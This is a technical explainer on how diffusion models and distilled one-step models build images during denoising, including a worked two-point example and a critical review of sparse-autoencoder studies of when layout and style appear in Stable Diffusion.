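# How a diffusion model's internal representations change during denoising, and what one-step models show of it

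## How diffusion models and one-step models make an image, and how their activations are read

A diffusion model is a generative model, usually of images, that uses a single neural network to turn random noise into a finished sample by removing the noise in many small steps. Engineers train the network by adding known amounts of noise to real images and adjusting the network until it recovers the originals as well as it can. To make a new image, a program called a sampler starts from pure noise and applies the trained network repeatedly, each time to a slightly less noisy input. Stable Diffusion, its larger successor SDXL and the newer FLUX are text-to-image models that work this way.

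A neural network computes in layers, and the numbers each layer outputs are its activations. An image classifier produces one set of activations per layer for each picture. A diffusion model produces a new set at every denoising step, so researchers can search across both layers and steps to find where a scene's layout or style arises. A one-step model turns noise into an image in a single pass, so they can search only across layers.

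### Adding noise and learning to remove it

Let $x_0$ be a clean image and $\epsilon$ an array of the same size filled with independent draws from the standard bell curve. The noisy image at noise level $t$ is

$$x_t = \alpha_t x_0 + \sigma_t \epsilon .$$

Papers differ in how they set the two weights. Many newer models use $\alpha_t = 1-t$ and $\sigma_t = t$, so that $t = 0$ gives the clean image and $t = 1$ gives pure noise. Others keep $\alpha_t$ at 1 and let $\sigma_t$ grow large, and still others shrink the image as the noise grows so that the total variance stays constant. Only the ratio of noise to image limits what a denoiser can work out, and rescaling converts one convention into another. Most large text-to-image models apply the same procedure to a compressed array, the latent, which a separate decoder turns into pixels at the end.

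A training example combines a random image, a random noise level and a random draw of noise. The network $D$ receives $x_t$ and $t$ and returns a guess at $x_0$. Song, Lorraine and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-student Diffusion Distillation for Better One-step Generators*, write the loss that training minimises as

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lambda_t \,\lVert D(x_t,t) - x_0 \rVert^2\right],$$

where $\lambda_t$ sets how much each noise level counts. The square in this formula matters a great deal for what follows. Many different clean images could have produced the same $x_t$, and the single answer with the smallest expected squared error is their average, with each image weighted by its probability given $x_t$:

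$$D^*(x_t,t) = \mathbb{E}[x_0 \mid x_t].$$

Statisticians call this average the posterior mean. In a diffusion model, it is the clean-image estimate, the network's prediction of the finished image from the current noisy input. The estimate is sharp when the noise is low, because almost only one image fits the input, and blurry when the noise is high, because it averages the many images that fit. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives this as the reason one cannot stop after the first pass and keep the result.

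Some networks instead predict the noise $\epsilon$, or the velocity $v = \epsilon - x_0$, which is the direction from the clean image to the noise. Either prediction, combined with $x_t$, gives the clean-image estimate. For instance, with weights $1-t$ on the clean image and $t$ on the noise, $\hat{x}_0 = x_t - t\,v$.

### The sampler

A deterministic sampler moves from noise level $t$ to a lower level $s$ by mixing the current noisy image with the clean-image estimate:

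$$x_s = \frac{s}{t}\, x_t + \left(1 - \frac{s}{t}\right)\hat{x}_0 .$$

With fifty equal steps, the first step runs from $t = 1$ to $t = 0.98$ and moves the noisy image 2 percent of the way towards the estimate. The last step moves it all the way. The early estimates are blurry, but this does little harm because the sampler moves only slightly towards each one before the network makes a new estimate from a slightly cleaner input.

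As the steps shrink, the procedure approaches an ordinary differential equation, $dx/dt = v(x,t)$, whose solution carries each initial noise to exactly one image. DDIM, a widely used sampler, is deterministic in this way. A random sampler removes somewhat more noise at each step and then adds a little fresh noise back, so the same initial noise can lead to many images. Ideal deterministic and random samplers produce the same distribution of images, although they carry a given initial noise to different images.

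Both are slow, because the error of a step grows with its size and a sampler that takes few steps drifts off the true path. Better numerical methods have cut the number of network evaluations from hundreds or thousands to as few as 10 or 20, according to Lai and colleagues, and going much lower requires training a new network.

The denoising trajectory is the sequence of noisy images from $t = 1$ to $t = 0$, together with the network's activations on them. "Early" always means high noise.

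### Text and guidance

A text-to-image model receives a prompt as well as noise. A text encoder turns the prompt into a list of vectors, roughly one per word, and cross-attention layers inside the image network give each image location a weighted mix of those vectors, with weights that the network computes. The training target becomes $\mathbb{E}[x_0 \mid x_t, c]$, the average of the clean images that fit both the noisy input and the prompt $c$.

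In practice this makes images that follow the prompt too loosely, and nearly all multi-step models correct it with classifier-free guidance. The sampler runs the network twice at every step, once with the prompt and once with an empty one, and exaggerates the difference. Zhou, Gu and Wang (2025), in *Few-Step Diffusion via Score identity Distillation*, write the guided estimate as

$$D_\kappa(x_t,c) = D(x_t,\varnothing) + \kappa\,\bigl[D(x_t,c) - D(x_t,\varnothing)\bigr].$$

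A scale of $\kappa = 1$ leaves the ordinary estimate unchanged. Larger values tie the image more closely to the text, reduce the variety of images that one prompt yields and, when too large, damage quality. Guidance also complicates the study of activations, because each step has two sets of them, one with the prompt and one without. For $\kappa$ above 1, the guided estimate extrapolates beyond the average of images that fit the input, so an object can stand out in it more strongly than the evidence in $x_t$ warrants.

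### Two kinds of network

The older design is the U-Net. A down-sampling path lowers the resolution of the array stage by stage, a bottleneck processes the smallest version, and an up-sampling path restores the full size. Skip connections copy activations from each down-sampling stage to the matching up-sampling stage, so fine spatial detail can bypass the bottleneck. Stable Diffusion and SDXL use this design, as does SDXL Turbo, a distilled version of SDXL that needs only one to four steps. In *One-Step is Enough*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) count eleven transformer blocks in SDXL Turbo that bring in the prompt by cross-attention. These blocks are spread across the down-sampling path, the bottleneck and the up-sampling path.

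Diffusion transformers such as FLUX cut the array into small square patches, turn each patch into a vector, and send all the vectors through a stack of blocks of equal width. Each block adds its update to a running sum called the residual stream. Every block also rescales its activations according to the noise level. A small model of this type has 12 blocks and uses vectors of 768 numbers.

This difference in shape affects what researchers can measure. In a diffusion transformer, every block's output has the size that the last layer expects, so researchers can apply the last layer to an earlier block's output and look at the result. The bottleneck of a U-Net, however, has a lower resolution than the U-Net's output, and some of the information about the image bypasses it.

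### A two-point example

Suppose that the entire data set consists of two "images", each a single number, $+1$ and $-1$, with equal frequency. Keep the weight on the data at 1, so that $x = x_0 + \sigma\epsilon$. By Bayes' rule the odds that a given $x$ came from $+1$ rather than $-1$ are

$$\frac{e^{-(x-1)^2/2\sigma^2}}{e^{-(x+1)^2/2\sigma^2}} = e^{2x/\sigma^2},$$

and the average of $+1$ and $-1$ under these odds is

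$$D^*(x,\sigma) = \frac{e^{2x/\sigma^2}-1}{e^{2x/\sigma^2}+1} = \tanh\!\left(\frac{x}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

When $\sigma = 10$ and $x = 5$, the ideal clean-image estimate is $\tanh(0.05)$, or about 0.05. This is almost halfway between the two possible clean images, because noise ten times as large as the signal could easily have produced a 5 from either.

In this notation the deterministic sampler follows $dx/d\sigma = (x - D^*)/\sigma$ as $\sigma$ falls to zero. A path that starts at $x = 0$ stays there, and paths never cross, so one that starts above zero stays above zero. From $x = 5$ the sampler therefore always ends at $+1$. An ideal random sampler reverses the noising process exactly, so it ends at each value with that value's posterior probability, which for $+1$ is $(1 + 0.05)/2$, or about 0.525. The outcomes differ even though both samplers use the same network and get the same estimate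 from it at this point.

The table shows the deterministic path down from that starting point. In one dimension the path is easy to compute because a point stays at the same percentile among all the points at each noise level, here the 69th.

| Noise $\sigma$ | $x$ on the path | Clean-image estimate | Chance that a random sampler started here ends at $+1$ | Push that would turn the deterministic path to $-1$, in units of $\sigma$ |
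|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.00 | 0.05 | 0.525 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1.58 | 0.17 | 0.587 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.998 | 0.999 | 1.70 |
| 0.1 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 9.70 |

In the convention that weights the image by $1-t$ and the noise by $t$, a noise level of $\sigma = 10$ corresponds to $t \approx 0.91$, and $\sigma = 1$ corresponds to $t = 0.5$.

Raya and Ambrogioni (2023), in *Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking in Generative Diffusion Models*, analysed the same two data points for a random sampler. They found that the choice between them depends almost entirely on the noise the sampler adds around one critical moment, when the centre becomes unstable and small fluctuations grow. Earlier fluctuations die away because the sample is pulled back towards the centre, and later ones die away because it is pulled towards the nearer data point. In their scaling, which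 shrinks the data as the noise grows, the critical moment comes when the weight on the data reaches $\sqrt{\sqrt{2}-1}$, or about 0.64, and the noise is about 1.2 times as strong as the signal.

A one-step model that copies the deterministic sampler does not have this time, so given $x = 5$ at $\sigma = 10$, it must return $+1$ at once. The ideal denoiser at that noise level is a nearly flat line through zero with a slope of 0.01, while the function the one-step model must learn jumps from $-1$ to $+1$ at zero. If the model were instead trained with a squared-error loss against the results of a random sampler, it would return 0.05, because the average again minimizes the error.

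### Four meanings of "when"

Claims that layout appears early in denoising, or texture late, can mean at least four different things, and the example pulls them apart.

A property is *determined* once the rest of the process can't change it without outside intervention. Under the deterministic sampler, the initial noise determines the sign of the result. Once the prompt and settings are fixed, it also determines every other property of any image such a sampler makes. Under the random sampler, the sign becomes determined gradually, mostly around $\sigma = 1$. It therefore makes little sense to say when a model determines the layout without naming the sampler.

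A property is *decodable* from activations if a readout fitted on other examples can predict it. To predict where the deterministic sampler will end, a readout needs only the sign of $x$, and it is right every time at any noise level. For the random sampler at $\sigma = 10$, the same readout is right for about 54 percent of starting points, and no readout can do better, because the outcome also depends on noise that has not been drawn yet. A readout with unlimited capacity could run all the remaining steps of the deterministic sampler itself and so "decode" the finished image from the initial noise. Success is informative when the readout is simple, such as a linear map, because the network must then have done most of the computation already.

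A property is *visible* in the clean-image estimate when the estimate has settled on a value for it. In the example, the estimate rises slowly from 0.05 to 0.17, reaches 0.66 at $\sigma = 1$ and is almost $+1$ by $\sigma = 0.5$, long after the deterministic sampler's outcome became certain. Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025), in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, found the same gap in Stable Diffusion v1.4. They predicted the outlines of the objects in a scene from activations recorded during the first of fifty steps, when the clean-image estimate showed nothing recognisable. They used DDIM, so the layout was determined from the start, but the estimate was still an average over many possible layouts and looked like none of them. The example does not predict that such a simple readout would succeed on a real network, which is the empirical part of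 their result.

Whether an intervention can still change the property depends on the noise level and the sampler. At $\sigma = 10$, a push of half a standard deviation of the noise is enough to send the deterministic path to the other side. At $\sigma = 0.1$ it takes nearly ten standard deviations, so an intervention of fixed relative strength that works early will fail late. Under the random sampler, moving $x$ from 5 to $-5$ at $\sigma = 10$ lowers the chance of ending at $+1$ only from 0.525 to 0.475, while flipping 0.79 to $-0.79$ at $\sigma = 1$ lowers it from 0.83 to 0.17. A small early push can therefore decide the outcome under the deterministic sampler but has almost no effect under the random one. A failed late intervention does not show that the activations have lost the property. In the last row of the table, the push fails because it is too weak, even though the activations hold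 the property more clearly than at any earlier stage.

### Training a student to take fewer steps

Distillation trains a student model to imitate an already trained teacher in fewer steps. The student usually has the teacher's architecture and starts from its weights, which is one reason to expect some of the teacher's internal features to remain. Lai and colleagues divide distillation methods into those that copy the teacher's path from noise to image and those that copy only the distribution of its outputs.

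*Progressive distillation* copies the path in rounds. A student learns to cover in one step what the teacher covers in two:

$$\text{student}(x_t;\, t \to t-2h) \;\approx\; \text{teacher}\bigl(\text{teacher}(x_t;\, t \to t-h);\; t-h \to t-2h\bigr).$$

The student then becomes the teacher for the next round, and six rounds reduce a 64-step sampler to one step. In each round, the student trains only on inputs at the noise levels where its own steps begin. The number of these levels halves each round, so the final one-step student trains only on pure noise, though its weights derive from earlier networks that were trained at the other levels.

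*Consistency* training asks for a direct jump to the clean end from anywhere on the path. For two points $x_t$ and $x_s$ on one deterministic trajectory the student $f$ must satisfy

$$f(x_t,t) = f(x_s,s), \qquad f(x_0,0) = x_0 .$$

In the two-point example, 5 at $\sigma = 10$, 1.58 at $\sigma = 3$ and 0.79 at $\sigma = 1$ all have to map to $+1$. The student trains across the whole range of noise levels, so it can run at any of them. Several related methods learn such jumps without a teacher, including jumps to noisy endpoints.

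*Adversarial distillation* adds a second network, the discriminator, which learns to give high scores to real or teacher-made images and low scores to the student's. The student's loss is $-\mathbb{E}[C(\hat{x}_0)]$, where $C$ is the discriminator's score of the student's image $\hat{x}_0$. An average of several plausible images is blurry and gets a low score, so this loss pushes the student towards sharp, definite images. It also makes training unstable and the images somewhat less diverse. SDXL Turbo was trained with this method, and FLUX-schnell, the fast model in the FLUX family, was trained with a variant that works on latents.

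Training involves two separate sets of noise levels, those of the student's input and those at which the discriminator compares images. In *NitroFusion* (Chen, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues, 2024), for example, the student starts from pure noise and produces an image in one pass. The training procedure then adds noise to that image and to the teacher's, at level 10, 250, 500 or 750 on a scale that runs to about 1,000, and the discriminator scores the noisy versions. The student therefore learns from comparisons at four noise levels, although its own input is always at one. Extending the same network to four steps took further training, one added step at a time.

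SDXL Turbo and FLUX-schnell can produce usable images in one step or four. Both networks therefore work at several intermediate noise levels, and researchers can compare their activations from step to step. This does not imply that the networks also work at arbitrary noise levels in between.

*Distribution matching* drops the teacher's path altogether. Call $p_t^{\theta}$ the distribution of the student's images after noise at level $t$, and $p_t$ the same for the teacher's or for real images. The student minimises

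$$\mathbb{E}_t\left[\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p_t^{\theta} \,\Vert\, p_t\bigr)\right],$$

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another. Nobody can compute it directly, but its gradient has a simple form, which Song and colleagues spell out. Training keeps two denoisers: the frozen teacher, and a copy that learns continuously on the student's own images. Noise goes onto a student image, both denoisers estimate the clean version, and the student's image moves in the direction of the teacher's estimate minus the copy's. Where the two agree, the student is already making images at the right rate.

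For the two-point data, this objective is met whenever half of the inputs yield $+1$ and half yield $-1$. A student that sent every positive input to $-1$ and every negative one to $+1$ would have a loss of zero. So distribution matching alone does not ensure that a student produces the same image as the teacher from a given noise. The original version of the method adds a second loss on pairs of noise and image from the teacher, which restores much of the pairing. Anyone who compares the activations of teacher and student on the same noise needs to know whether training included such pairs.

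The student in this family also receives pure noise, while the comparison runs over many noise levels. Zhou and colleagues replace the KL divergence with a squared difference between the two denoisers' outputs. They fix their one-step student's noise label at 625, on a scale of about 1,000. The teacher receives that label with a mixture of image and noise, but the student receives it with only noise, at the corresponding strength.

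The four-step version trains at labels 625, 468, 312 and 156, and each step after the first adds fresh noise to the previous output. Earlier work ran a one-step student through such a chain without training it for that. A student can run at noise levels it was never trained on because it takes the label as an input. But the training objective does not constrain what it does at those levels, so activations from them are weak evidence about how the model normally makes an image.

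### Reading activations

An activation vector in these models holds around a thousand numbers, and single numbers rarely correspond to anything a person can name. A common explanation is superposition, the idea that a network stores many more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept a direction of its own and using only a few at a time. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to recover those directions. Its encoder turns an activation $x$ of length $d$ into a much longer list of coefficients $z$, and its decoder rebuilds the activation from them:

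$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b))\bigr), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b .$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and TopK keeps the $k$ largest coefficients and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts the two matrices and the offset $b$ to make $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$ small. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a feature, one direction in the learned dictionary, and the matching entry of $z$ gives its strength at a particular place in the image. Explained variance measures the quality of the reconstruction as

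$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert x-\mathbb{E}x\rVert^2},$$

so that 1 means a perfect copy and 0 means no improvement on always returning the average activation. A larger $k$ raises it and makes each activation harder to describe in a few words.

Surkov and colleagues train such autoencoders on what a cross-attention block of SDXL Turbo adds to the residual stream, with one vector for each position on a 16 by 16 grid. They collect 384 million vectors for each of four blocks from 1.5 million prompts, each run for a single step. Their best dictionaries have 5,120 features, of which at most 160 are active at one position. Tinaz and colleagues use nearly the same method on Stable Diffusion v1.4, with 200,000 prompts and fifty steps, but they train a separate autoencoder for each of three blocks at each of three moments, $t = 1$, $t = 0.5$ and $t = 0$. Much of the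 disagreement in this field comes from the choice between training one dictionary on one step and training several along the trajectory.

A readout shows only that activations and images are correlated. To test whether a feature has an effect, researchers add a multiple of its direction, $x' = x + \beta f$, at chosen positions while the model is generating, and look for a change in the image. Guidance can interfere with this test. If the feature shifts the network's output by $\delta$ and the experimenter adds it to both passes, the shift cancels inside the bracket of the guidance formula, so the guided output shifts by only $\delta$. Surkov and colleagues instead add the feature to the pass with the prompt and subtract it from the pass without. If the network responds linearly, the total shift is then $(2\kappa - 1)\,\delta$, which is thirteen times as large at $\kappa = 7$. Two studies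 that report the same $\beta$ may therefore have shifted the output by very different amounts. SDXL Turbo runs without guidance by default, so it doesn't have this problem.

The output-head readout needs no extra training. Asiimwe, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Depth as Time in One-Step Generative Models*, take the activation $h_i$ after block $i$ of a diffusion transformer, apply the model's own last layer $W_{\text{out}}$ to it as if the remaining blocks did not exist, and convert the result into an image:

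$$v_i = W_{\text{out}}(h_i), \qquad \tilde{x}_0^{\,i} = x_t - t\,v_i .$$

The result is a clean-image estimate for every depth. Each estimate shows what is visible at that block, in the sense of the two-point example, but it can miss content that an SAE or a linear probe would decode from the same activation.

Three groups have used these tools and reached different views of how an image takes shape inside a network. Tinaz and colleagues argue that layout, style and texture form at different noise levels, so researchers can see how they arise only by measuring throughout denoising. Surkov and colleagues hold that features learned from a single step are enough, because they can also be used to describe and steer multi-step generation. Asiimwe and colleagues argue that a one-step model goes through something like the stages of denoising from layer to layer in its single pass.

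## The view that content appears in stages and must be studied over time

The main evidence for this view is a study of Stable Diffusion v1.4 that Tinaz and colleagues presented at NeurIPS 2025. They divide denoising into three stages. In the early stage, the model sets the composition, meaning which objects the image contains and where they are. By the middle stage, the composition is fixed but the style can still change, and near the end only small details of texture can. Sparse autoencoders trained on SDXL Turbo had already produced features that people can name. Tinaz and colleagues accept that result but object that SDXL Turbo, as a one-step model, cannot show how such features develop.

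Other researchers had already noticed that coarse structure appears in the first steps. Tinaz and colleagues predict an image's layout from named features, then edit such features at different times to see what changes. They report that layout edits work early and fail in the middle, while style edits fail early and work in the middle. This pattern can't arise just because the network becomes harder to influence as the noise falls, since every kind of edit would then work best at the start. So if the edits are otherwise comparable, layout and style must be open to change at different times, and studying a single moment would not show this.

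### Recording and naming the features

Tinaz and colleagues recorded three blocks: the bottleneck, where the grid has 8 by 8 positions, and the nearest cross-attention block on each side of it, where the grid is 16 by 16. They ran the fifty steps at a guidance scale of 7.5, kept the pass with the prompt separate from the pass with the empty prompt, and allowed either 10 or 20 active features per position. Three blocks, three noise levels, two passes and two sparsity settings make 36 autoencoders, each with 5,120 features.

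The quality of the reconstruction changes during denoising. With the prompt and 20 active features, explained variance in the bottleneck is 63.3 percent at $t = 1$, 57.0 percent at $t = 0.5$ and 57.3 percent at $t = 0$. The corresponding figures are 65.3, 52.9 and 52.5 percent in the up-sampling block, and 60.5, 45.1 and 44.8 percent in the down-sampling block. In all three, explained variance drops in the first half of denoising and then barely changes. The activations evidently become harder to describe with 20 features as the image takes shape. Because the dictionaries leave between a third and a little over half of the variance unexplained, the activations may still contain a concept at a noise level where no feature for it is found.

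To name the features, Tinaz and colleagues generated images from 40,000 further prompts and annotated them with three existing vision models, which list the objects in a picture, find each one and trace its outline. A feature takes on an object's name when the region where it is active matches the object's outline closely enough. The measure of the match is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two regions share divided by the area that they cover together:

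$$\mathrm{IoU}(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

The threshold for a name is 0.5. For example, one feature from the first step has the names "field", "pasture" and "football field", and others have "tree" or "building". The more common method is to show a language model the captions of the images that activate a feature most and ask for a summary. Tinaz and colleagues avoid it because language models make mistakes about counts and positions, and because the cost limits each summary to a few images per feature.

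Each feature also gets a vector, the average of the Word2Vec vectors of its names. Word2Vec is an older system that gives similar vectors to words that appear in similar contexts. The names come from object-detection software, so they describe objects such as dogs much better than styles of painting, which matters for the style experiments.

### Predicting the layout from the first step

For the layout test, Tinaz and colleagues used 5,000 new prompts. At each position, they combined the word vectors of the most active features. If the result was close enough to the vector of a noun in the prompt, they marked the position as belonging to that noun. They then compared the marked region with the vision models' outline of that noun in the finished image. They excluded nouns that the vision models did not find in the image.

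At $t = 1$, partway through the network's first pass, bottleneck features reach a mean IoU of about 0.26. In one example, the prompt asks for several men walking on dirt with palm trees behind them. The features already contain a rough region for each of these, well before any of them appear in the clean-image estimate.

Accuracy then rises and levels off by $t = 0.5$. The predicted masks at $t = 0.5$ and $t = 0$ look much alike, but the later ones follow finer distinctions. For example, the mask for a church leaves out the doors and windows at $t = 0$, which suggests that more specific features now cover those areas. Accuracy levels off partly because of how it is measured. The score compares the predicted masks with the vision models' outlines, which are often less accurate than the masks at $t = 0$, so it could miss improvements after $t = 0.5$.

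The scores for the other blocks follow the same pattern. Tinaz and colleagues plot these scores without listing them, and rank the up-sampling block highest, then the down-sampling block, then the bottleneck, which has the coarsest grid. The figure of 0.26 therefore comes from the least accurate of the three blocks.

An IoU of 0.26 means that two regions of equal size share about 41 percent of their area. For a square object half as wide as the image, a prediction of the right size would have this IoU if it were shifted sideways by 29 percent of the image's width. "Rough layout" is a fair description, but it is hard to say how impressive the result is because Tinaz and colleagues report no baseline.

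Such a baseline could be high, because main subjects tend to be near the centre of a picture and sky tends to be at the top. Suppose that a square object half as wide as the image is equally likely to lie anywhere inside the frame. A centred square of the same size, placed without using the activations, then scores a mean IoU of about 0.41. If the object is only three tenths as wide as the image, a centred square of matching size scores about 0.12. Whether 0.26 beats a centred mask therefore depends on how large the objects in the test images are. A better control would compare each predicted mask with the same noun's outline in an image made from different noise. Any accuracy that remained would come from general information about where such objects usually appear.

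The pass with the empty prompt is a partial control. At $t = 1$ its only input is noise, so its activations cannot contain information about which objects the prompt asks for. Tinaz and colleagues can still extract a coarse layout from them, though less accurately than from the pass with the prompt. That accuracy must come from the particular noise, from regularities in where objects usually appear, or from both. Some features seem suited to capturing these regularities because they are active in the same corner or along the same edge whatever the image shows. A feature that is always active along the bottom edge could easily be labeled "grass" and then improve the score on every prompt that mentions grass.

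Regularities probably don't explain the whole result. Under DDIM, the initial noise and the prompt determine the layout, and the published examples show masks that follow particular scenes. But a few examples aren't enough to show how much of the 0.26 is specific to the image.

Tinaz and colleagues also measured whether the features become more specific. The names attached to one feature grow more alike, with an average similarity to their common centre of 0.588 at $t = 1$, 0.639 at $t = 0.5$ and 0.664 at $t = 0$. The average similarity between different features falls from 0.433 to 0.363 to 0.344. This fits the view that concepts gradually become more precise. However, a feature gets its names from its overlap with objects in the finished image, and early activations match the outlines of those objects less well. A feature that stands for one thing could therefore get a mixed set of names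 at $t = 1$ because its activations are slightly out of place.

### Moving objects and changing style

To move an object into a region $S$, Tinaz and colleagues find the set $C$ of features whose names include the object. The aim is to make these features strong inside $S$ and absent elsewhere. Because the autoencoder reconstructs activations imperfectly, they leave the rest of the activation alone and add the feature directions to it:

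$$\tilde{\Delta}[i,j] = \begin{cases} \Delta[i,j] + \beta\,\lVert z[i,j]\rVert \sum_{c \in C} f_c & \text{if } (i,j) \in S, \\ \Delta[i,j] - \sum_{c \in C} f_c & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Here $\Delta[i,j]$ is the block's contribution at position $(i,j)$, $z[i,j]$ is the list of feature strengths there, $f_c$ is the direction of feature $c$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the edit. Outside $S$, the formula subtracts one unit of each feature, however active the feature was, so the edit is not quite equivalent to setting the features to a fixed value inside $S$ and to zero outside, as Tinaz and colleagues describe it. With $\beta$ in the hundreds or thousands, the edit mostly adds the object inside $S$ and does comparatively little to remove it elsewhere.

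All edits act on the bottleneck. The early edit covers noise levels from 1.0 to 0.6, the middle edit 0.6 to 0.2, and the final edit 0.2 to 0. The main experiment tries to move a bee, a book and a dog to each quarter of the image in turn. Early edits put the object in the target quarter and leave other things in place, such as a flower that appears with the bee. Middle edits distort the image without moving anything. In one case, a book stayed in the middle of the scene and a tea cup in the target quarter turned into a second book. Final edits change only small details.

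A larger test adds an apple, a banana, a cat, a car, a phone, a door and a bird. A separate segmentation model scores how strongly each pixel matches the object's name, and an edit succeeds if the centre of mass of those scores falls in the intended quarter of the image. Early edits succeed 80 percent of the time, middle edits 35 percent and final edits 23 percent. Chance would give 25 percent. Tinaz and colleagues treat 35 percent as no better than chance, but they do not state how many images they used. If they made one image for each of the forty combinations of object and quarter, chance alone would give at least 35 percent about one time in ten. If they made a thousand images, 35 percent would be good evidence that some objects can still be moved in the middle of denoising.

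Style is a property of the whole image, so for style they add a single feature $f$ everywhere:

$$\tilde{\Delta}[i,j] = \Delta[i,j] + \beta\,\frac{\lVert z[i,j]\rVert}{\sum_{i',j'} \lVert z[i',j'] \rVert}\, f .$$

The fraction divides $\beta$ among the 64 positions of the bottleneck, so $\beta$ for style and $\beta$ for layout are on different scales. From the dictionary for $t = 0.5$, they chose features for a cartoon look, beach scenes and paintings. At the other noise levels, they took the features whose word vectors were closest to those of the chosen features.

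In the middle of denoising, the features give the image a cartoon look, a sandy texture or smooth lines while objects keep their places. A stronger edit gives a stronger style. Over a wide range of edit strengths, the matched features at $t = 1$ rearrange the scene without giving it the intended style. Those at $t = 0$ only change the texture slightly.

To quantify the effects of editing, Tinaz and colleagues edited images from 1,000 prompts and measured the results with CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text. They count an edit as a success if it moves the image any closer to the average of the feature's names. They also report LPIPS, which measures how different two images look, with 0 meaning no difference.

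| | Early | Middle | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise levels at which the edit is active | 1.0 to 0.6 | 0.6 to 0.2 | 0.2 to 0 |
| Strength $\beta$ of layout edits | 4,000 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Object ends up in the chosen quarter | 80% | 35% | 23% |
| Strength $\beta$ of style edits | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| Image moves closer to the style feature's names | 69% | 93% | 78% |
| Average gain in CLIP similarity | 0.007 | 0.021 | 0.006 |
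| Change in the image (LPIPS) | 0.653 | 0.385 | 0.114 |

The paper's text swaps the success rates of early and final style edits, so the table here follows the averages of the individual features. An edit that changed images at random would raise the similarity about half the time, so the size of the gain is more informative than these seemingly high rates. The gain is three times as large in the middle as at either end. Early edits change the image most but bring it hardly any closer to the style, as the three-stage account predicts.

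One weakness is that the three columns measure similarity to somewhat different lists of words, because the names belong to whichever feature the experimenters used at each noise level.

### Whether the edits are comparable

The argument from the crossing pattern requires that the edits differ mainly in timing, which is doubtful for layout. The middle edit had a tenth of the early edit's strength, and the final edit had a quarter of the early edit's strength and ran for half as many steps. In the two-point example, the push needed to change the outcome also grows relative to the noise as denoising proceeds, so a fair test might need stronger late edits. Still, the middle edits were strong enough to distort the image and to replace a tea cup. Raising $\beta$ further might well ruin the image before it moved the object. In that case, this kind of edit could not change the layout in practice,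 whatever information the activations still held.

The very large strength used early in denoising is puzzling. If the feature directions have length one, as is common for sparse autoencoders, a $\beta$ of 4,000 far outweighs everything else the block contributes at the chosen positions. In an earlier workshop version, Tinaz and colleagues suggest that the edit must be this strong because information bypasses it through the skip connections and the pass with the empty prompt. The skip connections are a plausible cause, but the empty-prompt pass is less so, because guidance amplifies an edit to only the prompted pass by roughly the guidance scale if the network responds linearly. Placing a dog in the top left corner with such a strong edit shows that the bottleneck can determine the layout, but it is weaker evidence that the model normally uses these features to place dogs. Equally strong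 edits along unrelated directions would help to show whether the features themselves matter, but the published comparison is only with chance.

Skip connections may also help explain why late layout edits fail. Denoising ends on the clean-image estimate, so a late edit that moved the dog to a new corner of the estimate would also move it in the finished image. Evidently the edits do not change the estimate that much. Perhaps no part of the network could do so at that stage, because the input is nearly clean and shows where the dog is. But the layout may also travel mostly through the skip connections by then, so that the bottleneck has lost its influence. Tinaz and colleagues edited only the bottleneck. Editing the up-sampling block would be a natural way to check, since its features predict the layout best and the skip connections have begun to rejoin the main path there.

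The difference in strength does not affect the style results, but they depend on how the experimenters matched style features across noise levels. Two features can have similar object names but different effects on style, so the early edits might have failed because they used the wrong features. The cartoon feature is number 1,722 in all three dictionaries, which would be very unlikely if each dictionary's 5,120 features were numbered independently. The autoencoders may therefore have started from the same random weights, which could make the matches better than word similarity alone would suggest.

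In the workshop version, Tinaz and colleagues tested this more directly, with four features they picked by hand from the dictionary for $t = 1$. The images that most activated these features had a consistent look: comic book covers and posters, computer screens, books, and game art. When the researchers added one of the features during the first 40 percent of denoising, the resulting images shared patterns of lines and edges but no artistic style. So bad matching does not seem to be the only cause of the early failure, though four features are a small sample.

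These hand-picked features complicate the claim that style "emerges" in the middle of denoising. The images that activate them most strongly already share a style, and Tinaz and colleagues find features active across the whole image, which they take to represent style or setting, at every noise level and in every block. This is expected, because the model receives the prompt, such as a request for a comic book cover, from the first step. Some information about style is therefore probably decodable at $t = 1$, even though adding the feature there does not produce the style. The experiments support the narrower claim that intervening on single features in the bottleneck controls style best in the middle of denoising.

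### Evidence from other models

Tinaz and colleagues argue that the same order should appear in other architectures, but they did not test this. *Toward Early Quality Assessment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) provides some support. It studies Stable Diffusion 2 and two diffusion transformers, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and Large, using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most and can display them as a picture. In all three models, the layout and the outlines of the main objects become stable in some of the layers within roughly the first 30 percent of denoising, while fine detail is still missing.

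These pictures suggest that layout also appears early in models other than U-Nets. But they start about a fifth of the way through denoising, so they do not test whether the layout can be read during the first pass. Judging stability by eye from a few prompts is also less precise than computing an IoU.

*TRACE* (2026), a method for giving an existing image a new style, starts denoising at a noise level of 0.7. Higher levels risk changing the layout and the identity of the objects, and very low levels leave little room for the new style. This agrees with the view that layout forms before style, but the evidence is a series of clean-image estimates, which show what is visible, not what the activations contain.

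Neither work repeats the crossed test of layout and style edits. The tools to run it in a transformer exist, since *D-Scope* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders to steer diffusion transformers. Running it in a transformer without long skip connections would also help us understand Stable Diffusion v1.4, where information can bypass an edit through those connections.

### How many moments are needed

Measurements at three noise levels can show that something changes, but they give little information about when. The layout test skips about 25 steps between $t = 1$ and $t = 0.5$, so the layout could become readable gradually or, as theories of sharp transitions predict, within a few steps. The experimenters chose the boundaries at 0.6 and 0.2 themselves, and edits in narrower windows might reveal a different number of stages.

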